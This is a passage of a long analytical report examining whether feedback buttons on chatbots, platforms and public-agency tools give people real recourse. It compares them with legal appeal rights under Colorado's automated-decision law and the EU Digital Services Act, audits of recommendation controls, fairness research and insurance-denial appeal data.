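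The August draft would help the woman whose back pay made her income look too high for housing benefit. Once she had corrected her monthly income, she could have the agency rerun the decision with the right figure and send her the result. Where possible, the agency would have to suspend the refusal while it corrected the data. The draft also presumes that review is commercially reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing. But she would first have to find the error. One of the draft's examples of an acceptable explanation is that the applicant's income is above the programme's $75,000 limit. That is hardly more helpful than what the chatbot told the woman, so she would also need to request the underlying data. A public agency may not have these duties at all, because the bill as introduced placed them on "a person doing business in Colorado",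 even though it listed public benefits among the decisions covered.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, an October comment by Kerry Thornhill on the rules, made a similar point about explanations. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that her file lists four months' experience and the job requires twelve, she can check the record or question how the employer counted.

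The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Businesses thought the revision still went too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the section on human review was still more prescriptive than the law. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, wanted stronger rules. The office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". It must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law starts to apply, so organisations will have very little time to build a compliant request page.

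### The Digital Services Act: a flag with legal consequences

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, attaches legal duties to a kind of feedback button that people already use. It governs how online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok moderate posts and accounts, which they do largely with automated systems.

The process can begin when someone flags a post as illegal. Article 16 requires the service to provide an easy electronic way to do this that lets people give their reasons, the exact location of the post, and usually their name and email address. The service must confirm that it received the report, then tell the person what it decided and how to challenge the decision. A one-click flag with no room for a reason, like Vine's, would not meet this standard.

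The DSA protects the person whose post is removed as well as the user who pressed the button. Article 17 entitles that person to a statement of reasons that sets out the facts, the rule she broke, any use of automation and her options for redress. She also gets one when the platform acts on its own initiative.

Either of them can then complain to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months after the decision. Under Article 20, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must also send a reply that explains its reasoning and lists the remaining options. The article's text, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints.

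The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking these rules, partly because users who appealed did not appear to be able to explain why they disagreed or submit supporting evidence. This suggests that a button that only registers disagreement is inadequate, even if it triggers a review.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems by February 2026, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The figures do not show whether the platforms were right to reverse those decisions or to keep the other 70%. But they are good evidence that a cheap, simple control can produce tens of millions of remedies when the law obliges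 a company to reconsider.

It is less certain that a person reconsiders the decision. The appeals averaged roughly 225,000 a day. According to an argument published on Verfassungsblog (2024), an academic website on constitutional law, the phrase "under the supervision of" may allow staff to oversee the complaints system without examining every complaint. If so, someone who objects to an automated decision could receive another that is nearly as automated.

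### Outside review that platforms can ignore

The last step before court is an out-of-court dispute settlement body. Regulators in EU countries certify these bodies as independent, platforms bear most of the cost, and users pay little or nothing. By mid-2026 there were nine. They can recommend that a platform restore a post, remove one or reopen an account, but under Article 21 the platform only has to engage with them in good faith, not follow their recommendations.

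Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) has the most complete recent figures. The centre, which covers six platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, received more than 24,000 disputes that year and was able to consider about half of them. Its decisions took 65 days on average. That is much faster than a British benefits tribunal, though the tribunal's decisions are binding and the centre's are not.

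When the centre saw the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. As with British tribunals, selection bias makes this figure a poor guide to how often platforms are wrong in general. The rate was 63% when users wanted a post taken down, 52% when they wanted their own post restored, and about a third when they wanted their account back.

These percentages describe a minority of the centre's work. Its decisions break down as follows:

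| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Found for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |

A default decision favours the user, but nobody independent has considered whether the platform was right, and the platform can carry on as before. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but obtained enough material to review fewer than 150 of them. It reports that platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. The people who lost most, such as those whose income depended on an account, were therefore the least likely to get a real review.

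Some users do get what they asked for. A Czech photographer whose artistic nude Facebook had removed took the case to the centre in December 2025, and the photo was back by March. The centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups that had reported hateful posts. It disagreed with the platform in 68% of them, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

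The centre has little systematic data on what platforms do with its decisions, but User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, collects such data on its own cases. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that in 2025 the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in 64.9% of cases. The rate was nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, so they have an interest in the system's success.

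Even the 64.9% slightly overstates how well the system works, because it includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Eder and colleagues also report how often complainants got the result they wanted, which was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta. Whether a complaint is worth making could therefore depend heavily on the company, even when the type of complaint, the body hearing it and the law are the same.

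Many of the successes came before any ruling. User Rights passes the complainant's explanation to the platform at the start, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform corrected its decision at that point. Similarly, in British benefit appeals, the department often concedes before the hearing. The prospect of outside review seems to be part of the reason in both settings, although a platform has less reason to concede if it knows it can disregard the reviewer.

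Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe, defends the non-binding decisions in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, arguing that they push platforms to reconsider and together reveal patterns of poor moderation. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and it lists carrying out these bodies' decisions as one way to do so. So a decision that fails to get a particular post removed might still help a regulator act against the platform. This would mostly benefit future users, while most of the hateful posts the three groups reported remain online.

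### What falls outside

These laws mostly do not cover ordinary chatbot answers, which are what people rate most often. Article 22 of GDPR and its British replacement apply only to significant decisions about a person, and Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to decisions based on a high-risk system. A chatbot that misstates a tax rule has not made a decision about anyone, even if the user relies on the answer and loses money. The DSA's complaint process covers what platforms do with their users' posts and accounts, so it does not apply to a private answer that a model generates for one person.

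Colorado's bill, as introduced, expressly excluded general chatbots if nobody marketed or configured them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibited that use. It also excluded content moderation, product recommendations and the routine "communication of decisions". In the housing benefit case, the bill could therefore cover the refusal but would exclude the chatbot's message about it, which is what the thumbs-down was attached to.

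Colorado passed a separate law on chatbots in 2026, which also takes effect in January 2027. According to the summary in the state Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the user is talking to an AI, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and prepare for conversations about suicide. None of those duties gives a user a way to dispute an answer.

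GDPR offers a partial exception when a chatbot makes a false statement about a real person. That person can invoke the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but would have to send the company a request that identifies the error.

For other bad answers, people have to rely on general law. Jake Moffatt bought full-price tickets after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards, and he kept a screenshot of the answer. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline responsible for what its chatbot said and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

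## What does a person get back after pressing the button?

Someone who presses thumbs-down under a chatbot's wrong answer sends the company a copy of the conversation, and the main chatbot makers promise very little in return. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, got his money from Air Canada by taking a screenshot to a tribunal. On video services, clicking "not interested" can change what the same person sees next, though audits disagree about how much.

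### Where a rating goes

ChatGPT users can tell OpenAI not to train its models on their conversations. But if they then rate an answer with either thumb, OpenAI may still use that entire conversation for training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also keeps the whole conversation for up to five years when someone presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use it to assess how well its services work, carry out research, study how people use the services and train models. Before using the feedback, Anthropic separates it from the user's ID, such as their email address.

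Under each answer from Google's chatbot, Gemini, a user can press "Good response" or "Bad response", choose a reason and add a comment. Google then also receives the conversation, along with any personal content that Gemini took from connected apps, according to *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) adds that if the user has turned off the setting that saves her activity, Google also collects the last 24 hours of her chats. Specially trained teams review the material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

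However, human reviewers do not see everything that people rate. Some people use Gemini Notebook, Google's research tool, through an employer or school. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* says that no reviewer will look at these users' uploads, questions or answers, even if they rate an answer. That protects confidential documents, but someone at Google who sees a thumbs-down cannot check what was wrong. In the main Gemini app, people with school accounts cannot add a comment, so they can only vote and perhaps choose a preset reason.

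Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a reply, a case number or a deadline in these articles, nor does Google in its instructions for rating an answer. Separating ratings from accounts helps privacy but makes it harder to reply. Suppose the woman who was refused housing benefit had asked one of these chatbots for the deadline for her appeal, and it gave her the wrong date. A reviewer might read the conversation months later, notice the mistake and help to correct the model, but have no way of telling her.

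Microsoft handles feedback on Copilot, its AI assistant, differently when people use it at work or school. According to Microsoft, the organisation's IT administrator can see the feedback with the user's name on it. Microsoft also tells administrators that, by default, people who use its office software have access to a portal where they can follow up on their feedback. This at least makes a reply possible. But an employee may hesitate to criticise the tool if her IT department can read her comments, and following up on product feedback is not the same as having someone reconsider a decision.

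A user with a more serious objection can report it. In ChatGPT, she presses thumbs-down, opens a list of issues and chooses "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported material and apply filters so that ChatGPT relies less on unreliable sources. In *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), a page about content moderation, OpenAI commits to telling people "as appropriate" whether it acted on their report. Gemini's "Bad response" option starts only the ordinary feedback process, but a separate menu item, "Report legal issue", lets people ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data about them, a right they have under GDPR.

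*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a September 2025 test of whether OpenAI replies to reports. Researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, and reported the 20 most harmful answers. They did not use the thumbs buttons, but the web form that OpenAI directs people to when it explains how it complies with the EU's Digital Services Act. After two weeks they had received one reply, which came after seven days, did not identify which report it answered, and offered no next step.

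This was a small test by a critic of the company. OpenAI may also have treated 20 reports from one account on one day as a single batch. But these were formal reports of serious harm to an apparent child, and an ordinary thumbs-down is unlikely to get a better response.

The same companies do open a case when a user appeals a decision they made about her. Between January and June 2026 Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. Roughly 11% of appeals succeeded, although some may concern earlier bans. OpenAI also has an appeals form, and reverses its action if the appeal succeeds. A user who is wrongly banned loses her account, so it makes sense to have a stronger procedure for bans than for disappointing answers. But Anthropic's figures show that a chatbot maker can reconsider individual decisions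 in large numbers.

### Oregon's "early-warning radar"

Government agencies have more reason to reply, because the people who use their chatbots may depend on the agencies for money or services. The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (June 2026), part of its policy on responsible AI, covers AI systems that an agency builds or configures. Under it, agencies should measure satisfaction at each use and let staff and the public give feedback that a human reviews.

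The recommended form starts with a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs-down, the user can pick a category such as "wrong", "incomplete" or "unsafe", describe the problem, attach files and leave an email address. The official responsible for the tool, or a delegate, should read the feedback regularly, sort it by severity and use it to correct data and improve the system. Before an agency continues to use a tool, that official should be able to say that if someone flags an answer as wrong, "a human will actually see it, and repeated issues will change the system".

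That is a clearer commitment than the chatbot makers give. The form would also let the woman in the housing benefit case explain the back pay and attach her payslips. She could leave her email address, but the stated purpose is to let the agency ask her further questions, and nobody has to tell her what happened.

The policy describes feedback as "a good early-warning radar" that helps the official in charge find problems and judge their extent. On that view, her message is useful mainly as a sign that other people may have the same problem. If enough people report the problem, the agency should fix the system, but nothing in the ordinary procedure prompts it to revisit her refusal.

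The policy has a stronger rule for higher-risk uses of AI, where users must be able to escalate an issue to a human "for review and response". This is the only place where the policy uses "must" about feedback. The rest describes what agencies should do. A response would be a real addition, but the state is still developing the detailed requirements, and the current text doesn't set a deadline or require the reviewer to have power over the decision. If Oregon adds both requirements, its feedback form could become the first step in an appeal.

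### What the same person sees next

On a video service, a rating usually stays attached to the account, so it can affect that person's later recommendations. Chatbot makers differ. Anthropic does not combine feedback with a user's other conversations, so a thumbs-down on one of Claude's answers should not shape that user's next chat. If users let Google save their activity, it keeps their feedback with that activity and may use saved activity to personalise its services. Researchers have audited video services much more thoroughly than chatbots, and three studies have tested whether the video services' buttons work.

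The largest study, *Does This Button Work?* by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected data from 22,722 volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly divided the volunteers who opted in among six groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a signal that its own controls can send: a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the watch history. The fifth group had a button that did nothing, and the sixth had no button.

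People who reject a video may see fewer like it even if the button does nothing, perhaps because they have lost interest in the subject and started watching other things. Comparing real signals with the fake button separates the button's effect from that of changing habits.

Mozilla defined a bad recommendation as a video similar to one the user had rejected. Research assistants and a machine-learning model judged the similarity. The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of bad recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, a dislike 12%, and "not interested" 11%. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 of the participants and reported that people felt the controls did not change their recommendations at all.

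A second study, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), found the same button much more effective. It used automated accounts that behaved like viewers. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism or left-wing politics, then repeatedly tried one way of getting rid of that topic. "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a playing video, but watching the topic had barely affected those suggestions in the first place.

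The gap between 11% and 88% is more likely to come from the studies' designs than from a change in YouTube's algorithm, since Liu and colleagues collected their data in August 2022 and Fortune (2022) reported Mozilla's findings that September. Each time one of Liu and colleagues' automated accounts loaded the homepage, it looked for a video on its assigned topic and pressed the button if it found one. Mozilla's volunteers pressed when they chose, on videos about any topic, and could keep watching similar ones. Even volunteers with the fake button could also press YouTube's own buttons, which would make the real signals look weaker by comparison. The two studies also counted different things. A homepage can show far fewer videos on a broad topic and still include a few that closely resemble one the user rejected.

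The 11% is the better guide to what most people get from the button, because it is closer to the result of ordinary use. The 88% is roughly what the button can do for someone who presses it relentlessly and watches nothing that contradicts those presses.

Many people don't get even that, because they don't know about the button. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% didn't know "not interested" existed. Among those who did, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5. They thought "don't recommend channel" worked better, which matches Mozilla's findings but not Liu and colleagues' own findings.

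The most recent evidence comes from a study of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, May 2026), which trained automated accounts to simulate an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. By the end, the chosen topic made up 38% to 45% of the feed, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for an untrained account.

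The researchers then copied each trained account's viewing history onto several new accounts, which TikTok treated as if they had watched the videos. Accounts with identical histories could then behave differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The researchers could not statistically distinguish the last figure from that of a feed with no personalisation.

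Kaplan and colleagues ran the full experiment five times for each topic. In the last stage, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and began watching it again. The researchers recorded a relapse if one of these accounts then received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that had kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Runs in which "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
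|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button therefore usually had a stronger and more lasting effect than skipping, though five runs per topic are too few to say much about the differences between topics. The relapses count less against the button because these accounts had also started watching the topic again, and a user who has changed her mind would want TikTok to respond. But for someone trying to give up gambling, a lapse is when the earlier "Not Interested" matters most, and in one of the five gambling runs its effect did not last.

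TikTok puts the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it. The automated accounts used it on every video they recognised as on their topic. Kaplan and colleagues accept that real users may get weaker results, and that a statistically clear reduction can still fall short of what people expect when they say they are not interested.

These audits are the best evidence that pressing a button can help the person who pressed it. For a benefit claimant, though, the equivalent would be a better decision on her next claim, which would not help her pay the rent she already owes.

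### Being heard

A button might still be worth having if it made people feel heard, even when nothing changed. Psychologists call the chance to state one's view "voice", and have known for decades that it can make a decision seem fairer to people who had no influence over it.

The classic experiment is by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 students a task with a goal to meet. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. A feeling of control accounted for only part of the benefit of speaking, which suggests that people also value the opportunity to speak for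 its own sake.

This is the most promising result for feedback buttons, since a thumbs-down, like the students' opinions, comes after the decision and may have no effect on it. But the students were asked for their opinion in person and answered in their own words. A person who presses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can express very little and cannot tell whether anyone received the feedback.

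Asking people for their opinions can also backfire if they conclude that the request was insincere. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel surveyed employees about managers who ask for opinions without meaning to consider them. Employees who believed their managers did this tended to speak up less, and there was more conflict among colleagues. A survey cannot prove that the insincere requests caused the conflict, but someone who has sent a dozen careful comments through a feedback box and never had an answer might react similarly.

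Studies of automated decisions are less encouraging than the 1990 experiment. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment on decisions to remove social media content, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants disputed more than the particular decision. Some objected to the use of automation, to inconsistent enforcement, or to the aim of moderating content at all. A better appeal form for a single post would not settle these objections.

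An experiment at Delft University of Technology had a more positive result. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank turns down her loan application. Different participants read different versions, which varied in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether a human oversaw the algorithm, whether Kim could contest the decision, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home.

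The right to contest clearly made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations improved participants' opinion of the information Kim received, but human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair they thought the procedure was. It made no difference whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. Participants' view of the procedure also predicted their overall verdict better than their view of the information did, so a bank that wants customers to accept its decisions has some reason to offer an appeal.

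Yurrita and colleagues measured the fairness of the procedure with seven questions, and the improvement from the right to contest was far larger on the question about whether the decision could be corrected than on the others. This is unsurprising, since the participants had just read that Kim could contest the decision.

Even with a formal way to contest the decision, participants on the whole did not believe that Kim had a say. They answered questions about Kim's voice and influence over the outcome on a scale from −3 to 3, where negative scores meant disagreement. With a right to contest, the average score for voice rose from −1.84 to −0.81 or −0.65, depending on the form the challenge took, and the average score for influence rose from −1.69 to −1.21 or −1.30. These results are exploratory because the researchers had not planned the tests in advance.

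Their written comments help to explain this. Seventy-five of the 267 wanted more human involvement, including some who had read that a human oversaw the algorithm. Some wanted Kim to be able to discuss her circumstances with a bank employee. A human who checks the system's work out of sight is apparently a poor substitute for one who talks to the customer. The success of spoken evidence at British benefits tribunals suggests that talking to people also improves decisions. However, 47 participants liked that an automated process could give Kim a quick answer.

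It isn't clear why the right to contest helped in Delft when Vaccaro and colleagues found no benefit from appeals. The settings differ, and people may expect less from Facebook than from a bank. Or it may be more reassuring to read that someone else can appeal than to write an appeal oneself. Neither experiment tested a thumbs-down, but people who doubt that a formal challenge gives them any influence are unlikely to think that a thumbs-down does.

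### Does the button keep people from appealing?

A feedback button often achieves nothing for the person who presses it. More seriously, it may harm people by diverting them from a real appeal. The woman refused housing benefit might press thumbs-down, believe she has registered her objection, and wait for an answer while her time to appeal runs out. This could happen even if nobody at the agency intended it.

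The Delft experiment gives the charge some indirect support. Participants thought a procedure was fairer when they knew Kim could contest the decision, even though they doubted she had any influence. An agency that described its thumbs-down as a way to "challenge this decision" might reassure people in the same way without actually letting them contest it. The companies' menus could also mislead someone in a hurry. In Gemini, a person who finds a false statement about herself may well press "Bad response", which is directly under the answer, and never open the menu that contains "Report legal issue".

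On the other hand, some people seem to know the difference, like the eBay users in Frik and colleagues' test who skipped the thumbs when they imagined a serious problem. A button can also lead people towards a more formal procedure, as ChatGPT's thumbs-down does when it offers "Safety or Legal concern" as one of the choices. And the survey of social media users described earlier found that many people fail to appeal for other reasons, so feedback buttons are not the only cause.

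None of the audits or experiments described here measured whether ratings divert people from real appeals. The audits recorded which videos appeared in a feed, and the experiments asked for opinions about appeals. In these studies, people with something to lose never had to choose between a rating and a real appeal. The claim that ratings divert people is therefore plausible but unproven, and the size of any effect is unknown.

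An agency could fairly easily measure whether a feedback button diverts people from appealing. It could place a thumbs-down button beside half of its online refusal notices, chosen at random, and compare how many people in each half appealed in time. If fewer of those who saw the button appealed, that would be good evidence that it diverted them. If more did, pressing it may have been a useful first step. The agency should also ask people who pressed the button whether they thought they had appealed, because even if appeals rose overall, some people could have missed the deadline because they believed they had already appealed.

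## Who complains, and who stays silent?

Most people who could object to a decision never do, whether by button, form or tribunal. Those who do are not a random sample, because they have noticed that something went wrong, decided that someone else is responsible, and thought it worth objecting. A button makes objecting easier but does little to help people notice the problem.

### Naming, blaming, claiming

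The best-known account of how an injury becomes a complaint is *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980), which divides the process into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising that an experience has been harmful. In one of the paper's examples, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They named the injury when they began to see their condition as a problem.

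Blaming means holding someone responsible and believing that something could be done about it, however unlikely. A shipyard worker does this when he attributes his illness to his employer or to the company that made the insulation. He makes a claim when he tells them so and asks for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if they refuse, offer less than he asked for, or delay so long that he takes it as resistance.

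People drop out at every step, but Felstiner and colleagues argued that most do so early, before the person or organisation responsible hears from them. Some never realise they have been harmed. Some blame themselves, which makes them less likely to complain, and others complain only to friends.

The woman in the invented case who was refused housing benefit could drop out at any of these points. She knows the agency thinks her income is too high, but she may assume the agency is right. To name the problem, she has to discover how the system treated her back pay. She might then blame her employer for paying her late, or herself for filling in the form badly. How easily she can reach the agency matters only if she blames it.

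Automated decisions can make naming, or recognizing that one has been harmed, even harder. A job candidate whom an AI agent never shows to a recruiter hears nothing and has little reason to suspect a mistake. Kritzer, who studies how lawsuits develop, calls this first obstacle the "recognition barrier".

A survey from the same period suggests that people are fairly assertive once they have named a problem and blamed someone for it. *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1980) reports on telephone interviews with about 1,000 households in each of five American court districts. The interviewers asked about problems from the previous three years, mostly ones worth at least $1,000. Of every 1,000 grievances, about 720 led to a claim, 450 to a dispute and 50 to a court case. About two-thirds of the claims produced at least a compromise.

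But the survey could count only the problems that people recognized as problems, so it doesn't measure how many went unrecognized. A thousand dollars was also a lot of money in 1980, and people probably let smaller matters go more often.

Only 29.4% of people with a grievance about discrimination made a claim, compared with at least 79.9% for every other kind of problem. Miller and Sarat suggested that someone turned down for a job needs another job more than a fight with an employer she no longer wants to work for. Victims may also blame themselves or fear the stigma of complaining. This is a worrying precedent for automated hiring, where discrimination is one of the main concerns.

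Another 26.6% of people with discrimination grievances had complained without asking for anything, which is the closest thing in the survey to a thumbs-down. A feedback button might well lead more people to complain this way, but they would still not have asked anyone to change the decision.

### How often people press, and how often they appeal

Users rate chatbots less often than any of these figures suggest. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding chatbot that Google provides to its own developers. The sample was 372 regular users, who sent the chatbot about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations over nine weeks. These users rated about 200 of its answers (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%).

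These were professional developers who had already made more than ten requests with the tool, so the low rate is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill or access. Nam and colleagues attribute it to people having little motivation to interrupt their work.

The 99.4% of answers that went unrated were not necessarily satisfactory. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of the developers' follow-up messages, and it classified about 7% of all messages as negative. That is roughly 2,500 messages, more than twelve times the number of ratings of either kind. When two of the researchers checked samples by hand, they agreed with the model on 85% of the negative ones. A negative message does not prove that the preceding answer was wrong, since people can be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand. Still, developers expressed frustration to the chatbot far more often than they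 rated its answers.

Developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the chatbot in the next four. The correlation was weak (0.15), but it fits the idea that some dissatisfied users leave without saying why. Benefit claimants, by contrast, usually have no other agency to go to.

People object more often when they stand to lose medical care, though those who object are still a minority. American insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before providing a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare insurance. In 2024 the insurers offering these plans wholly or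 partly denied 4.1 million requests, and 11.5% of those denials led to an appeal. The appeals succeeded at least partly in 80.7% of cases.

For every 1,000 denials, then, there were about 115 appeals, of which 93 succeeded. The other 885 denials stood because nobody appealed. The figures do not justify applying the 80.7% success rate to them and concluding that some 700 more patients would have won. The share of the 1,000 denials that insurers had reason to reverse could be anywhere from 9%, if all 885 unchallenged denials were correct, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

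People with strong cases probably appeal more readily, as with British disability benefits, but many of the reasons people give for not appealing are unrelated to the strength of their case. A successful appeal also doesn't always prove that the original decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed.

Appeal rates also differ widely between insurers. At CVS Health, 19.9% of denials led to an appeal, compared with 1.6% at Kaiser. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated medical group, so its low rate may reflect a different relationship between doctors and insurer. It could also mean that Kaiser's denials were more often right, which is consistent with its overturn rate of 51%, the lowest of any insurer. But an insurer whose patients did not know they could appeal would also have a low appeal rate.

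Newer figures show lower overturn rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private insurance that states provide for people on low incomes), and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace.

The fall from 80.7% to 67% in Medicare Advantage does not show that appeals became harder to win. The 2024 figure pools appeals from all Medicare Advantage insurers. The 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest, and KFF weighted the average by enrollment, so an insurer with many members strongly affects the result even if it had few appeals. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals behind their percentages.

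Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three markets compared for 2025 in which a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to consider appeals more carefully in the first place. Online platforms and British benefit officials also often concede when they expect an outside review.

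Both sets of figures include appeals that doctors made for patients, as they often do. KFF does not separate these from appeals that patients made themselves, so the share of patients who objected without professional help must be lower than 11.5%. Many of the denials also involved no AI. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but they do not have to report how many denials it contributed to, though a bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to do so. Both sets of figures are therefore evidence of how people respond to denials in general, but not of whether they are more willing to challenge an AI decision than a human one.

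### Why people don't appeal

*How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026 by the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, analysed survey answers from 4,589 privately insured adults aged 19 to 64. About one in five said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care a doctor had recommended for them or a family member, and only about half of those had appealed.

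That is still much higher than 11.5%, but the two numbers measure different things. The survey covers younger people with private insurance and relies on their memories. People may forget a minor denial they let go, or describe an angry phone call as an appeal. KFF's figure counts requests in insurers' records.

Among people who did not appeal a refusal of prior authorisation, 43% said they doubted that an appeal would make a difference, 34% were not sure they had the right to appeal, and 32% did not know whom to contact, according to AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026). People could give more than one reason. When insurers refused to pay for care that people had already received, 56% of those who did not appeal were unsure they had the right to, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Commonwealth Fund*.

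Interviews that accompanied the survey show how these reasons combine. Oscar, a man in his thirties, was busy and afraid of damaging his credit record, so he paid for laboratory tests that his insurer had refused to cover. Sally did appeal over an ultrasound scan she had been told was covered. Staff transferred her back and forth, and she left voicemails that nobody returned for days.

A well-designed button would show people whom to contact, and a label such as "Appeal this decision" would show them that they have the right to appeal. The button would do less for people who think appealing is pointless. They have some grounds for thinking so, since a third of those who challenged a refusal of prior authorisation were refused again. Still, 30% got the care their doctor had recommended, and another 25% got approval for something different. People who gave up may have had weaker cases, but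 some were probably too pessimistic.

*Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills* (Duffy, Frasco and Trish, 2024) reports a survey of 1,135 American adults, of whom 203 had received a medical bill in the past year that their household disagreed with or could not afford. In 38.5% of these cases, nobody contacted the billing office. Of the people who stayed silent, 86.1% thought that making contact would not change the bill, while only 3.7% said they did not know how to do it.

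They may have been wrong about that. Of the 37 people who thought their bill contained a mistake and contacted the office, 25 got it corrected. The numbers are small, and people who were sure of the mistake were probably the most likely to call. Still, the results suggest that a simple way to complain is not enough if people expect nothing from it, and a feedback button that never produces a reply gives them little reason to expect more.

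People who stay silent can also lose care. *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) reports on another patient survey, in which most people who faced a delay or denial abandoned the care, although nearly half of those who appealed won.

### Who stays silent

People without a high school diploma appear less likely to complain. Duffy and colleagues estimated that they had a 20% chance of contacting the billing office about a problem bill, compared with more than 60% for every group with more education. However, only seven people with a problem bill had no diploma, and the margin of error runs from below zero to 47%. It is believable that this group complains less, but the sample is too small to establish how much less.

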